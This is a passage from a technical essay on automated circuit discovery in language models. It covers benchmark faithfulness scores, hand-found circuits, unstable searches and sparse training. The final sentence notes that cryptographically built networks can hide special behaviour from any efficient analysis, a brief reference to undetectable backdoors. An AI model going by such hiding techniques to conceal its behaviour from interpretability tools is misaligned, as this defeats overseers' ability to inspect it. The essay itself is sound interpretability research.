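These scores barely reflect how well a method does on very small circuits. They average over sizes from near zero to the whole model, so circuits with under 1% of the connections account for at most about 1% of that range. A method whose circuits failed completely up to 1% and matched the model perfectly from 2% up would score about 0.015, among the best results. In GPT-2 small, 1% is 325 connections, more than many published circuits contain.

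Another of the benchmark's metrics gives higher scores to circuits that favour the right answer more strongly. The best entry for GPT-2 scored 2.43, so its circuits favoured the right name more than twice as strongly as the full model did. Such circuits may be useful for finding components that help with a task, but they are not faithful.

Better optimisation in choosing connections is of limited use if their scores are inaccurate. One team in the competition selected connections with an integer-programming solver instead of a greedy rule, and removed connections whose scores changed sign between samples of the data. On eight of nine combinations of model and task, its gap was within 0.03 of the best earlier method's. On the ninth, its gap was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for the best earlier method.

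The benchmark also includes a model with a planted circuit for name completion. Attribution methods ranked a connection in that circuit above one outside it 71% to 81% of the time. The integrated-gradient method with the lowest rate, 71%, had a gap of only 0.03 on GPT-2, compared with 0.29 for a simpler method with a rate of 78%. The two tests used different models, but the contrast fits Hanna and colleagues' finding that overlap with a known circuit is no substitute for measuring faithfulness.

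### Six published circuits

Researchers often use circuits found by hand to judge the results of automated searches. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested four such circuits and two Tracr circuits against three strict criteria. The circuit should be as likely to outperform the full model as to underperform it. With the circuit removed, the model's performance should be unrelated to the full model's. The circuit should also have no unnecessary connections.

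Both Tracr circuits met all three criteria. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences met the last two, and one for completing Python documentation met only the last. The circuits for name completion and for completing a range of years, both in GPT-2 small, met none. About 20% of the connections in the name circuit and 50% of those in the year circuit could be removed without much loss of faithfulness.

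The first criterion counts how often the circuit outperforms the model but ignores by how much. A circuit that always scored 0.001 lower than the model would fail, while one with large errors in both directions could pass, so failing is weak evidence that a circuit is bad. The circuits did better on less strict tests. The two GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections.

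The answer keys contain unnecessary connections, so omitting some of them may be correct. For the year task, ACDC kept only 68 connections, all of which were in the circuit found by hand.

### Unstable circuits and mixed mechanisms

Mahale's experiments on name completion showed that reasonable changes in method can produce very different circuits. Some of this instability comes from the search. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC was sensitive to the choice of metric and, in one task, to the order in which it tested connections. It also tended to miss attention heads that work against the correct answer.

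A model can also handle the same task inconsistently. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* compares how Gemma-2-2B adds numbers of one to eight digits. The importance of its connections fell into about five patterns, depending on the lengths of the two numbers. Putting the longer number first produced a different pattern from putting it second, and accuracy sometimes differed by more than 20 percentage points between the two orders. A search that returned a single stable circuit for addition would hide this difference.

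Averaging over prompts can produce such a circuit. When Rai and colleagues mixed addition and box questions, 28% of the resulting circuit's connections appeared in both the addition circuit and the box circuit, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, and 2% in neither. They propose grouping prompts by their attribution scores and searching for a circuit in each group. Researchers still have to test whether mechanisms actually differ between the groups.

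### An easier question

A search can succeed without contradicting any hardness theorem if it does not have to find the smallest circuit. Khadka's comparison shows how much circuit size can vary between methods that meet the same faithfulness threshold. The table gives the number of connections each method needed to score at least 0.9.

| Behaviour | ACDC | Integrated gradients | MechRL |
|---|---|---|---|
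| Choosing "he" or "she" | 67 | 100 | 390 |
| Completing a range of years | 84 | 100 | 464 |
| Completing an acronym | 103 | 100 | 445 |
| Matching a verb to its subject | 163 | 700 | 440 |
| Completing a sentence with a name | 211 | 1,000 | 1,123 |
| Reasoning about opposite statements | 155 | 2,000 | 700 |

All these circuits would count as successes by the usual standard, although the largest is about 13 times the size of the smallest for the same behaviour. The minimum possible size is unknown, so even ACDC's circuits may be much larger than necessary.

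The easier question explains only part of the success, because finding a faithful circuit with 0.2% of the connections is still difficult. When Khadka replaced MechRL's circuits with random ones of the same size, faithfulness fell to about zero.

### Prompts from a template

The searches also look for circuits that are faithful on average over a set of prompts, so they avoid the coNP-complete problem of checking faithfulness on every possible input. Finding a smallest circuit is still NP-hard, even for a single input.

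Narrow prompts may help more in practice, because if every prompt has the same form, the search needs to find only one mechanism, and a few connections may be enough. In Bhaskar and colleagues' tests, ACDC and attribution patching were competitive with Edge Pruning for larger circuits when the prompts all used a single sentence template, but fell well behind when the prompts used 30 templates.

Patching also reduces what the circuit has to do. A removed connection still carries its value from the corrupted prompt, including everything the two prompts have in common, such as the grammar of the sentence, so the circuit only has to carry the difference between them. A circuit with 0.03% of CodeLlama's connections therefore could not evaluate Boolean expressions without the rest of the model.

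### Heads and layers as units

Most of these searches use larger components than the neurons in the hardness proofs, but this does not make the number of candidates small. The components are attention heads and whole perceptron layers, and GPT-2 small has only 156 of them. However, the searches choose among the connections between components, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, almost as many as the 36,864 neurons in its perceptron layers.

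Searching over larger units, such as attention heads and perceptron layers, does not remove the worst-case difficulty. In the simplified transformer without normalisation described earlier, we can give each vertex of a graph its own attention head and each edge its own perceptron layer. Each of these layers computes the AND of two heads, and the output is 1 only if enough layers are active. Choosing the fewest heads and layers that preserve the output then means finding a clique, as before. The construction needs a very deep network, so it is weak evidence about a model with twelve layers. Larger units could still help in trained models if they combine neurons that work together, because a search would then have fewer interactions to account for.

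### Structure in trained networks

The remaining possibility is that training produces networks in which small circuits are easy to find. The strongest sign is that crude scores often work. In a small model that completes Python documentation, attribution scores explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects of patching, yet Syed and colleagues found these scores competitive with ACDC at recovering known circuits. A rough ranking is enough if a few connections matter far more than the rest.

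The first three behaviours in Khadka's table fit this pattern, since sorting connections by score gives circuits about as small as ACDC's. For reasoning about opposite statements, sorting needs about 13 times as many connections as ACDC, so either the connections interact more or their scores are less accurate. Khadka left out the behaviour of continuing repeated sequences because a faithful circuit in GPT-2 small required a pool of about 16,000 candidates. Researchers tend to choose behaviours with compact circuits, which makes the searches look more successful than they would on a random sample of behaviours.

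SAT solvers are a precedent for success on hard problems, since they scaled well on most of the formula families that Zhang and colleagues measured. Those formulas come from engineered designs with regularities that help the solvers, and trained networks may also have helpful regularities. However, a SAT solver can prove that no solution exists, whereas a heuristic circuit search gives no evidence that its circuit is the smallest, so its failures are harder to notice. For example, ACDC's circuit for name completion turned out to be larger than necessary when a new method, Edge Pruning, found an equally faithful one with 2.65 times fewer connections.

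Adolfi and colleagues take the unfaithful, oversized and inconsistent circuits in the literature as a sign that trained networks lack such structure. The evidence here only partly supports them. The oversized circuits that Shi and colleagues tested were found by researchers rather than algorithms, and some inconsistencies come from the prompts or from the model's own behaviour. Edge Pruning did find much smaller circuits that ACDC, a popular search method, had missed. But Edge Pruning is also a fast heuristic, so this result is better evidence of a weakness in ACDC than of circuits in the network being hard to find.

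Researchers can also deliberately train structure into a model. In 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For a set of simple tasks, pruning these models gave circuits about 16 times smaller than pruning ordinary models with a similar training loss. This suggests that circuit size depends heavily on training, and that ordinary training produces much larger circuits than such tasks require. The sparse models were less capable for their size, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

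A network built to hide something may lack the structure that helps heuristics, because cryptographic constructions can produce networks whose special behaviour no efficient analysis can detect.
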